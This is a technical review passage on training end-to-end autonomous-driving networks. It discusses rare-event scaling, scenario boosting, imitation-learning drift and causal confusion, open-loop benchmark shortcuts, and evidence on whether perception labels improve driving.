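Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. At each training step, the computer estimates how to change the weights by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose that dangerous events have probability 10^(−r) and that ordinary examples contribute nothing useful on average. With one further assumption, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is at least 10^r times what it would be if the computer ignored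 the ordinary examples. For a one-in-a-million event, the variance is at least a million times as large, and offsetting that by averaging takes at least a million times as many examples.

Some researchers call the scarcity of safety-critical events in driving data the curse of rarity, and point out that it gets worse as cars get safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from. In safety-critical perception, ordinary examples often outnumber the important ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

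Their assumption that ordinary examples teach nothing about rare ones suits their own work, in which they train simulated traffic to behave dangerously around a car under test. The simulated traffic learns nothing about dangerous behavior from uneventful driving. The assumption suits a driving network less well, because a car that has learned to brake smoothly for queues and crossing pedestrians has learned part of what it needs to stop for a fallen rider.

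### Weaknesses in the calculation

The same objection applies more strongly to Mobileye's proof, which concerns a network with a single hidden layer trained on artificial data. In that data, 90% of the examples are of one common type with a coin-flip answer. The rest are rare types, and the answer for each can be set at random, so nothing the network learns about one type helps it with another. On the road, a person lying beside a scooter should teach a network something about a person lying beside a motorcycle, and Zheng and colleagues' tests with missing scenes show that networks do transfer some of what they learn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that large, deep networks would do even worse than their simple one.

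They also overstate the result by describing the obstacle as a fundamental limit on information. In their construction, a rare example always has the same correct answer, so a single sighting contains all the information a learner needs. A program that memorised rare examples would need about 1/p examples to see a type that occurs with probability p, and the training procedure accounts for any additional examples needed. Even memorising would still take 10¹⁰ times the data to cut error a hundredfold when β = 1.25, because the tail is so long.

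The result depends heavily on β, but its value doesn't come from driving data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use 1.25 because it gives an exponent of 0.1, close to the figure they quote for language models. For that figure they cite the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The Chinchilla formula includes a floor, as does the one Baniodeh and colleagues use for driving. Its exponents, about 0.3, describe only the loss above that floor. Leaving out the floor makes the exponent look much smaller. When Naumann and colleagues fitted their formula to their five smallest datasets, the best fit had no floor and an exponent of 0.13. Adding a sixth dataset gave a large floor and an exponent of 0.33.

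A language model's loss also measures how well it predicts the next word, and it can never reach zero because nobody can predict every word. Loss is different from a failure rate, but the calculation mistakenly treats it as one that must fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000. A network might learn to avoid every fallen rider while its average loss hardly changed, because such riders appear in so few examples. For the same reason, the steady improvement in the NVIDIA and Waymo studies is weak evidence that rare errors are falling too.

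Mobileye described the uncertainty more fairly in older slides. In the optimistic case, a few kinds of rare event account for much of the remaining risk, so fixing them helps a lot. In the pessimistic case, there are so many kinds that fixing any one makes no noticeable difference. Mobileye supported the pessimistic case with public reports on version 12.5 of Tesla's software, which Tesla has since replaced. Mobileye also competes with Tesla and, according to its *Autonomous Driving* news page, announced its own robotaxi business on June 16, 2026, less than three weeks after publishing the calculation.

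### Scenario boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not give up on learning from data. They propose to concentrate it on the car's failures, and their example is a motorcyclist lying in the road facing oncoming traffic. If such scenes make up a fraction p of the data, a network that fails in every one of them raises its average loss only by an amount proportional to p, so training hardly corrects it. Its average time between failures may look excellent, yet every car in the fleet would make the same mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, therefore replace the average with the worst scenario:

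min over θ of max over s of the average loss on G(s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, s is a scenario that someone can describe in words, and G(s) is a collection of variations on it. One program searches for the scenario with the highest average loss over its variations, and training then reduces that loss. The method is called scenario boosting, after boosting, an older technique that repeatedly gives more weight to individual examples a model gets wrong. In ordinary boosting, one mislabelled picture can dominate training. Averaging over many variations prevents this, because a labelling mistake in one clip is unlikely to recur in the others.

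Mobileye's search program, Meteor, uses a vision-language model and an index of millions of hours of driving. Another such model has described each clip in the index in about 120 words and scored it for qualities such as rarity and visibility. In one case, Meteor examined a failure and proposed that the network missed people when something hid their legs or head, which the study of hidden joints described earlier makes plausible. Meteor then searched the index for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the network also does badly on the clips found this way, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds the clips to the training data. When there are too few real clips, it generates more.

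By Mobileye's formula, the gain could be very large. When d is 1,000, raising a scenario's share of the training examples from one in a million to one in 10,000 cuts the number needed from a billion to 100,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give examples of what Meteor finds but don't report error rates before and after the extra training, so the real gain is unknown.

With β = 1.25, cutting error a hundredfold requires learning 10⁸ times as many kinds of event, far too many for Meteor to name one at a time. Scenario boosting can therefore work only if one description, such as people with hidden legs, covers a great many kinds. In that case, what a network learns from one kind also helps it with others, and the proof leaves out this transfer. So if scenario boosting works well, driving is probably much easier to learn than the figure of 10²⁰ suggests.

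Engineers who favour end-to-end learning can use the same remedy. Tesla already collects unusual clips from its customers' cars, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list this, simulation and added perception tasks as ways to strengthen the signal from rare events. However, explicit perception makes failures easier to find. If people have labelled a rider in a clip and the network detects none, Meteor has a failure to investigate. A network that outputs only a path may fail to detect the rider and still happen to choose a safe path, and the error then goes unnoticed until another rider lies in the car's way.

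Fixing failures one at a time can also create new ones. Liu calls this the seesaw problem in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. Engineers train a network on variations of one problem, and later a different side of it or an entirely new problem appears. To address this, his team trained on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses happen about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated tests, and they show how a car got out of danger. This training improved the car's safety performance by 90% on the university's test track. Scenario boosting should in principle also detect the seesaw problem, because a scenario that gets worse can become the new worst case, but only if Meteor retests the scenarios it has already fixed.

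## Whether copying drivers teaches the reasons for their actions

A network that learns from recorded driving can also fail in common situations, such as a left turn. Two well-known faults of imitation cause such failures, and more recordings of the same kind may not fix either. One is drift, in which small errors carry the car into positions that never occur in the recordings. The other is causal confusion, in which the network copies what drivers did but responds to something that merely accompanied their reason for doing it.

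### How small errors build up

Most machine learning methods assume that a system will see the same kind of examples in use as in training. Driving breaks that assumption, because every steering command changes what the cameras record next. Suppose a network chooses differently from the driver in a fraction ε of the recorded situations, and each step that goes wrong adds a penalty of at most 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the expected total penalty over T steps can be as high as T²ε, compared with Tε if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

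A network with an error rate of 0.0001 drives for 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. It would average 0.1 bad steps per drive if errors did not compound, and could average as many as 100 if they did. The worst case is possible because 0.0001 is an average over the whole drive, so all the errors might fall on the first step. The network would then go wrong in one drive in ten, and if it never recovered, all 1,000 steps of those drives would be bad. Even if the errors were spread evenly across the drive, a car that never recovered would average about 48 bad steps.

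Real cars usually recover, at least on a straight road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a much lower bound for such cases. If a competent driver who took over after any single mistake would lose at most u, the total loss is at most uTε. In the example, a u of 5 gives a bound of 0.5. But here ε is the error rate in the situations that the network itself gets into, and recordings of good drivers contain few of those.

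In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method developed by Ross and colleagues, engineers train a network on an expert's driving and then let the network drive. The expert supplies the action he or she would have taken in each situation the network gets into. The engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the process. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps by a human player did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of training, each of which added one lap.

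DAgger is harder to use on real roads, where a half-trained car would make its mistakes in traffic. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that manual labelling limits how far DAgger can scale. Tesla's customers provide similar corrections when they take over from the software, since they show how to recover from a position it reached. However, they correct only the mistakes they notice.

Steering and braking are continuous quantities, which may make drift worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of simple, smooth networks can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where small disturbances die away on their own. Where disturbances can grow on their own, no method that learns only from fixed recordings avoids this exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements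 in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, having the network commit to several actions at a time and collecting demonstrations that deliberately explore. The proofs of exponential growth concern specially constructed systems, so they don't estimate how fast a car drifts.

### Copying the effects of a decision

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with a hypothetical car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well. On the road, the network that can use the dashboard drives badly, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

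More recordings would not help tell cause from effect, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. Someone would have to switch the light on by hand and check whether the driver brakes.

Some misleading patterns weaken with more data. In Elluswamy's example of a network that brakes for shaking branches, a large fleet will also record many branches that shake while nobody brakes. The car's own speed and recent path are harder to deal with because they result from the driver's decisions, and so accompany those decisions in every recording. Engineers can't simply leave out the speed, because the car needs it to work out its stopping distance.

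De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in video games by showing the expert's previous action on the screen. In Pong, a network given this information predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in *Grand Theft Auto V*, where a network that received the car's past path matched held-out recordings better than one that didn't. When the networks drove, the one without the past path went nearly twice as far, with fewer than half as many interventions and about half as many collisions, though results varied a lot between runs.

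Their remedy treats each input feature as a possible cause of the expert's actions. Ten features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. They trained a single network to work with any combination hidden, then asked the expert about the situations where versions with different features hidden disagreed most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. When no expert was available, they had the versions play and compared their scores.

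*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example from driving called the inertia problem. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the car records ten examples a second. In 299 of the 300 examples, the right action is to stay stopped. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right 99.7% of the time, but once the car has stopped, it may never start again.

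Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. With more data, a larger share of drives failed because the car sat still, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. They then trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In an unfamiliar, empty town with new weather, this raised the share of successful drives from 66% to 90%, though some cars still stopped and never restarted.

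All of this data came from one small simulated town, where an automated driver held a steady 35 km/h on straight roads. Extra hours added little variety, so a fleet's recordings should work better. The results did not favour explicit perception either. In dense traffic in the new town, the network succeeded in 24% of drives, while two systems that also learned intermediate descriptions of the scene succeeded in 10% and 14%.

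Researchers still disagree about whether drift and causal confusion are separate faults. De Haan and colleagues think much of what people call drift comes from learning the wrong cause, while others attribute the same failures to drift alone. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a study of robots, notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or the burdensome remedy of asking an expert, as in DAgger. It calls the whole family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

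### ChauffeurNet

Waymo ran into both faults with a network that did not have to do its own perception. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018) trained it on about 60 days of continuous human driving, cut into roughly 26 million examples. Waymo's perception software drew each scene from above as a set of simple pictures showing the lanes, the traffic lights, the intended route, the car's own recent path, and other road users as boxes. From these, the network produced the car's positions for the next two seconds.

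When trained only to copy drivers, the network got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street or hit it, although there was room to pass. Using the car's recent path as input also caused a problem at stop signs. In the recordings, the driver had always begun to slow down before stopping, so a network could learn to stop only when the path showed the car already slowing. When such a network drives, it never stops, because no driver has begun to slow the car.

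To keep the network from simply extending the car's past path, Bansal and colleagues hid that path in half of the examples. To counter drift, they altered recorded drives by moving the car up to half a metre off its path and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then fitting a smooth path back. Some of the altered drives hit other cars or left the road, which never happened in the recordings, so the network could learn from added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In a random half of the examples, they trained the network only on these penalties and some related tasks, without requiring it to copy the driver.

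ChauffeurNet compares versions of its driving network on sets of 20 simulated scenarios. When the car approached a bend off-centre and at an angle, the network trained only to copy human driving never recovered, while the final version always did. In scenarios with a parked car in the way, the final version hit it 10% of the time, and every other version hit it about half the time. Yet the copying-only network stayed closer to the human's path than the final version did on an open-loop test, in which the network's predictions don't control the car. Choosing between the two by that test would therefore have favoured the version that drove worse in simulation.

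Waymo also ran the final network on a real car. It handled stop signs and turns, but Bansal and colleagues judged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

ChauffeurNet shows that explicit perception does not by itself prevent drift or cheating. But it made both much easier to correct, because moving a box in a drawing takes far less work than producing the camera images a displaced car would have recorded. Explicit perception also made it easy to test what caused each action. The team drew the same scenes with and without a stop sign, and with and without other vehicles, and the final network behaved correctly every time.

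### Planners that cannot see the road

A planner can closely match recorded driving without any view of the road, which is a warning about learning from such recordings. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) at the Chinese technology company Baidu built a small network whose only input was 21 numbers giving the car's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. On the nuScenes open-loop test, its planned positions were on average 0.29 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, two leading end-to-end systems that used cameras.

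Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the car's past positions, because a human driver had produced them, but kept its current motion and the command. They scored every planner with the same software and added a count of planned paths that hit a kerb or other road edge.

| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
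|---|---|---|---|
| Keep straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD with the car's speed | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD with the car's speed | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD without the car's speed | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD told half its true speed | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

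When Li and colleagues blanked the cameras, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its average error rose by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed it received raised the error more than eightfold, even with the cameras working normally.

The test itself explains much of why a blind planner does well. The car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so its current motion nearly determines where it will be over the next three seconds. The inputs also reflect what the human driver perceived. If the driver has begun to brake for a fallen rider, the inputs already include the deceleration, and a blind planner only has to continue it. Software derived even the turn command from where the car actually went in the next three seconds.

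Zhai and colleagues also found that the collision-scoring software divided space into such coarse blocks that it counted about 2% of the recorded human paths as collisions, although the drivers had hit nothing. Their planner's collision rate was 0.19% and VAD's was 0.14%, a difference of two or three of the 4,819 examples.

These results don't show that a car can drive without perception. Zhai and colleagues called their planner "an impractical toy", and the small blind network in the table crossed kerbs nearly twice as often as UniAD. Li and colleagues also trained a camera-only planner to map the road around it. Its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but it crossed fewer kerbs, and its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns made up only 13% of the test, so the benefit did not show in the average.

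A blind planner can fail when it has to react. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a closed-loop test with a stationary car placed in the way. The driving network slowed down when it had camera images, but without them it continued along almost the same path as in the original recording. This is only one example, but the averages on nuScenes leave out this situation.

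### Whether better tests have removed the shortcut

Using a larger, language-based model did not by itself make the nuScenes test more informative. *OpenDriveVLA* (2025) reports an average error of 1.34 metres for a version given images but not the car's current state, and 0.77 metres for a version given that state but no images.

Newer tests are harder to game. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan on what it would lead to, such as a collision or leaving the road, rather than on its distance from the human driver's path. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), removing the car's state, such as its speed, from a network's inputs lowered its NAVSIM score only from 86.8 to 86.2 out of 100. That is an improvement over nuScenes, where systems did much worse without this information. But the result does not show that a network that still receives the car's speed makes full use of the cameras.

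NAVSIM is also still close to an open-loop test, so it is a poor measure of drift. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, point out that it only includes situations the human driver reached, or ones close to them. They collected 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild real streets in realistic detail, and had six leading models drive them. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and their plans succeeded in 86–95% of turns on that test. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models passed 36% of turns on average. Recordings of human drivers passed 88–100%.

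Traffic rarely caused the failures, since in nine out of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle. Most models could also plan the turn correctly from the human driver's position. Gao and colleagues traced many failures to small errors in the car's heading inside the junction, which the model corrected too little. When they rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered, models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Uncorrected, an error of that size moves a car 70 centimetres sideways over the next ten metres. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error fixed about half of the failed turns, while rotating it in a random direction fixed almost none.

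Some of the gap between the two kinds of test has a simpler cause. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) finds that a plan can score well and still be hard for the car's control software to follow. A light smoothing step that made plans physically plausible was enough to win a closed-loop driving competition. Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any claim with both a test on real recordings and a closed-loop test in which other road users react.

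### A network that detects the obstacle and hits it

Larger models are still overly influenced by the car's own speed. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the lane. A simple program could tell from the model's internal numbers, almost without error, whether the obstacle was there, but 58% of the model's planned paths ran into it.

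In 24 scenes of a closed-loop test, the model had to brake to avoid a car that had stopped ahead in its lane. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its normal driving, but still hit the car in 13 scenes. Separate tests on ordinary recordings showed that its speed depended mainly on the car's past motion. Removing the record of that motion changed how far ahead the model planned to drive about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

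The written reasoning had little effect on the planned driving either. In one test, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only about 40 centimetres. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) raises the related possibility that models that reason in words score better because of new shortcuts in the language.

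Cercola and colleagues got the model to brake without changing its weights by adding a penalty, as it generated each path, for going past a safe stopping point. Given the obstacle's exact position, the model stopped in all 24 scenes. When they instead estimated the position from the model's own internal numbers, the share of paths that entered the obstacle's space fell from 65% to about 12% at new sites in the same simulator. This way of triggering the penalty did not carry over to a second simulator. Even after retraining there, it had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from one driving ahead.

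The obstacles were simulated and Alpamayo is a research model, so the collision rates can't be used to judge Tesla's or Wayve's cars. The result still matters for networks like Tesla's that can report the objects around the car, because a correct report doesn't prove that the car's path depends on it.

Cercola and colleagues also explain why recordings rarely reveal this fault. Human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle in their lane at speed, so nuScenes contains only a few such moments. In the rest of the dataset, a network that mostly keeps its current speed appears to drive well.

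### Training on the network's own mistakes

The most encouraging recent results come from versions of DAgger that need no human to label each situation. Gao and colleagues started with the lane-keeping model from openpilot, comma's open-source driver-assistance software, which was not designed for turns at junctions. They retrained 5% of the model's weights. Training on recorded driving raised its pass rate on turns in one simulator from 19% to 51%. They then let the model drive in the simulator and labelled each position it reached with a path back to the human driver's line. Training on these labels raised the pass rate to 76%.

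The model also improved in two simulators it had not trained in, where the rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47% over both stages. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in each of the three simulators. Collecting those examples took about 28 hours on a single graphics processor, which costs much less than recording more human driving. But the labels covered only steering, and the method needs a simulator that can rebuild the street.

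Training with deliberate pushes worked less well. Gao and colleagues pushed the simulated car off its line at junctions and trained the model to return, much as Waymo had done with ChauffeurNet. The model learned to recover from these pushes in 23 of 27 turns, compared with 14 for a version trained for just as long without them. But it got no better at turns without a push, and in one simulator it got worse. The researchers found that the extra training had taught it a new shortcut, relying on the navigation system's route line, which in one of the simulators was metres away from the lane at corners.

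Other researchers change the network's structure or scoring. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a network in which one branch plans from the surroundings alone, without the car's speed. The network relied less on the shortcut, though its main results come from nuScenes. Some teams fine-tune networks with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of resemblance to a driver. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on open-loop scores can make a car get ahead faster but with a smaller safety margin, so the choice of test matters there too.

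## Whether a driving network must be taught perception

Alpamayo planned paths into an obstacle even though an observer could tell from the model's internal numbers that the obstacle was in its lane. Perceiving a scene is therefore not enough for a network to drive well, but training it in perception may still help it learn to drive. Engineers can test this by training the same network with and without extra tasks, such as detecting objects, finding lanes or estimating depth.

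People who argue for explicit perception often conflate three claims. The weakest, that perception must happen somewhere in the network, is close to true by definition. A network that steers around a fallen rider must contain some numbers that differ between a lane with a rider in it and an empty lane, although nothing in the network has to correspond to the word "person". A stronger claim is that engineers must train perception with labels, because recordings of driving teach it too slowly or not at all. The third claim is that the results must be readable while the car drives.

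Engineers can train a network to detect people and delete the detector before the car drives, so the network learns from labels but produces no readable detections on the road. They can also train a network only on driving and later fit a small program that reads people's positions from the network's internal numbers. So an experiment that supports one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

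### DeepDriving's thirteen numbers

In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) objected to both of the usual designs. They considered it wasteful to describe the whole scene, because few of the detected objects affect the driving decision and the car needs only a direction and a speed. They thought mapping the image straight to a steering angle was too hard to learn, because drivers behind the same slow car may follow it or pass on either side, so nearly identical images are paired with different steering angles. They also thought a steering angle might be too weak a signal to teach a network which parts of the image matter.

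Their compromise was a network that turned each image into 13 numbers chosen for their use in driving. These were the car's angle to the road, its distances to the lane markings, and the distances to the cars ahead in its own and neighbouring lanes. A short program then did the driving, with a steering rule of:

steering = C · (angle − distance from lane centre ÷ road width)

C is a constant that depends on driving conditions. A car that is parallel to the road but off-centre by a tenth of the road's width gets a correction of 0.1C.

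Chen and colleagues collected 484,815 images from 12 hours of human driving in a racing game, which supplied the correct numbers for every image. Their system drove without collisions on tracks and among cars the network had not trained on. Its estimates of the distance to other cars were reliable up to about 30 metres, which was enough because the car never exceeded 72 km/h in the tests. A network that mapped images directly to steering followed empty tracks easily, but in traffic it drove erratically and often hit the car ahead.

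This comparison favoured the 13 numbers, because the direct network trained on only about 80,000 images of driving in traffic. Like any list fixed in advance, the 13 numbers also omit things that can matter, such as the distance to a person lying in the road.

### Solving vision for the network

Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, trained networks to steer a car along city streets in the game *Grand Theft Auto V* by copying the game's autopilot. One network received only the camera image. Another also received the correct depth of each pixel, its type (such as road or pedestrian), its motion and its surface colour, all taken from the game's software. Both trained on 100 routes and were tested on 40 routes in other parts of the map, where success meant finishing without an accident. The network with the extra information succeeded about twice as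 often.

A real car has no such source of correct answers, so the researchers also trained a network to estimate the extra information from the image and then steer. It also did much better than the image-only network. To check whether its size or structure explained the gain, they trained a network with the same structure but no labels. That network improved with more driving data, but needed about ten times as much to match the one trained with labels.

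On the training routes, all three kinds of network succeeded at least 97% of the time. The labels mattered on unfamiliar streets. Depth and object types helped most, while motion and surface colour helped less.

The standard training set was only 3.5 hours of driving, and a company with a large fleet might prefer to record ten times as much instead of paying for labels. But the networks only steered, while other software held the car at about 25 mph, and the test did not include anything like a fallen rider. Even a fleet may be unable to collect ten times as many examples of an event that rare.

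### Perception tasks in UniAD

The camera system UniAD has modules for tracking road users, mapping the road, forecasting movements, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning. Hu, Yang and colleagues (*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, 2023) trained versions with different sets of these modules and compared their planned paths on nuScenes.

| Tasks trained along with planning | Average error | Collisions |
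|---|---|---|
| None | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping and movement forecasts | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Those tasks plus occupied space | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All tasks, each with a separate output branch | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

The full system had 44% fewer collisions than the version trained only to plan. But when the tasks shared only the early, image-processing part of the network and had separate branches after that, planning was worse than with no perception tasks. In this test, perception labels helped only when the planner also received the perception modules' output.

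Most of the fall in collisions came with the prediction of occupied space, which UniAD also uses while driving. Software adjusts the planned path to avoid space the network predicts will be occupied, while keeping it close to the original. In a separate test by Hu and colleagues, this adjustment alone cut the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%, but moved the path about 7 centimetres further from the human driver's. UniAD's advantage therefore came partly from acting on a readable output and partly from what the perception tasks taught the network.

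All these figures come from nuScenes, where Li and colleagues found that a small network without cameras had the same collision rate as UniAD. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that UniAD plans much worse when it starts from general image-recognition weights instead of weights from BEVFormer, an earlier perception network. If the version with no perception tasks also started from BEVFormer, it had already learned some perception from labels, and the table understates the value of those labels.

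Better perception scores don't reliably bring better plans. In *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026), versions of a training method that lacked one part scored better than the full method on some measures of mapping or movement forecasting but planned worse. In *MAP* (2025), removing certain modules from an existing system hardly affected its planning. The researchers' own simplified system matched human paths well but had a relatively poor collision rate. They suspect this was because they had left out the modules for tracking, movement forecasting and occupied space.

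### Joint training in EMMA

Waymo's research network EMMA allowed a test with far more data. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted a small version of Gemini to take camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent path, and to answer in text. Depending on the request, the network could give the car's future positions, a list of objects with their coordinates, or the lanes ahead. The planning data covered about 203,000 hours of driving, and its only training target was where the car went next.

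The researchers trained the network on one task at a time and then on combinations. The table shows how much performance on each task improved compared with training on that task alone, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Tasks trained together | Planning | Object detection | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and detection | +1.4% (±2.8) | +5.6% (±1.1) | – |
| Planning and lanes | −1.4% (±2.9) | – | +3.5% (±0.9) |
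| All three | +1.4% (±2.8) | +5.5% (±1.1) | +2.4% (±0.8) |

Detection and lanes improved, but the change in planning is half its standard deviation, so the test found no clear benefit to driving from perception labels. Hwang and colleagues nevertheless describe this as an improvement in all three tasks. Learning to drive had a much clearer benefit for object detection.

That result gives some support to Elluswamy's view that driving data itself teaches perception, but EMMA was built on Gemini, which had already learned from a vast collection of images and text. When the researchers started with random weights instead, the average planning error on nuScenes rose from 0.32 to 0.37 metres. In one example EMMA slowed for a squirrel, although its driving data included no training in detecting squirrels, and Gemini may well have learned from pictures of them.

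On Waymo's own planning test, EMMA also performed about as well as two planners that were given an accurate description of the scene, prepared with lidar and human labels. Five seconds ahead, EMMA's average error was 0.68 metres, against 0.70 and 0.63 for the other two. Its error fell to 0.61 metres after further training on the large Waymo dataset, which the other planners did not have. This comparison was only open-loop.

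### Networks trained without perception labels

Several research groups train driving networks without any perception labels. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a network that condenses the scene into 16 groups of numbers, chosen according to the route instruction. The network learns from how the scene changes over time rather than from labelled objects.

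Many newer systems report scores on NAVSIM, the test of four-second plans described earlier. The table gives scores out of 100 on NAVSIM's first version, most of them from a comparison in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Source of its perception | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, no cameras | None | 65.6 |
| UniAD | Labels for several perception tasks | 83.4 |
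| TransFuser (also uses lidar) | Labels for objects and road layout | 84.0 |
| DrivoR | Image features learned without labels | 93.1 |
| DriveZero | A teacher that knows the exact scene | 94.8 |
| Recorded human drivers | – | 94.8 |

A system can reach a high score without a full set of perception tasks. But the systems at the bottom of the table are also newer and use better image features, so their scores don't isolate the effect of labels.

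*DriveZero* (2026) also shows how hard it is to avoid labels entirely. The paper describes a driving network that uses only cameras and never copies human paths. It learns from a teacher network that practised by trial and error and scored 95.8. The teacher received the true positions of everything in the scene, which people or software had to work out first. The driving network benefits from this perception work without doing the same task.

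*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of TransFuser trained with and without labels for objects and road layout. Labels raised its score from 82.6 to 83.6 on the extended measure introduced in NAVSIM's second version. The researchers then trained TransFuser to use features from general-purpose image networks. It scored 89.3 with labels and 89.1 without them when using the best of these networks, and 88.8 with labels and 86.4 without them when using the least useful.

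So labels helped most when the network had no better way to learn what was in the image. Good general features made labels almost redundant, and even the weakest of those features raised the score more on their own than labels did. This may also be why labels mattered so much to Zhou and colleagues' small networks and so little to EMMA. However, these are average scores, and labels for people lying down could add nothing to a network's average but still be necessary when someone is lying in the road.

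Zhang and colleagues tested harder conditions using the second version of NAVSIM. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that this version adds a second stage, in which the images depend on what the system did in the first. Some scenes start with the car out of position. The group trained six driving networks with perception software as a teacher and then removed the software, so the finished networks produced no readable objects.

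One method used labels to suppress features associated with sky, vegetation and buildings, and it raised the scores of all six networks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. The other trained networks to treat scenes as similar when they had similar traffic and called for similar paths. It raised DrivoR's score from 46.3 to 47.7 but lowered the scores of four older-style networks by up to 0.9 points. The gains are small, and DrivoR's 0.4-point gain from suppressing the background is well within the variation between training runs.

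When Zhang and colleagues crudely faded out the parts of DrivoR's input image that showed sky, vegetation and buildings, the score fell to 42.9. Engineers who decide what is irrelevant can evidently remove something the network needs, which was Elluswamy's complaint about fixed interfaces between perception and planning.

Perception can also correct the planner's training targets. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes training a planner to follow the lane centres that its perception modules found, and penalising paths that would cross other road users' expected positions. In closed-loop tests of merging and overtaking, aligning the path with the lanes significantly raised the success rate. This training uses perception to teach the reason for a manoeuvre, which a recording of the driver's path leaves out.

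### Reading a network's internal state

Researchers can check whether a network has learned perception without labels by training a probe, a very simple model that reads one kind of information from the network's internal numbers. *Orbis 2* (2026) froze a network that predicts how a driving scene will develop, then trained probes to assign parts of an image to 19 classes and to estimate depth up to 80 metres. Changing how the network learned to predict the scene improved both results.

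*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) points out that a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the network's internal numbers and see whether the plan changes.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed three kinds of network in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. One copied recorded driving, one learned by trial and error in simulation, and one forecast the movements of all vehicles. Their inputs were vehicle positions and a map, not camera images. The study therefore shows what networks infer from a scene that other software has already described, but it can't show whether perception arises from pixels.

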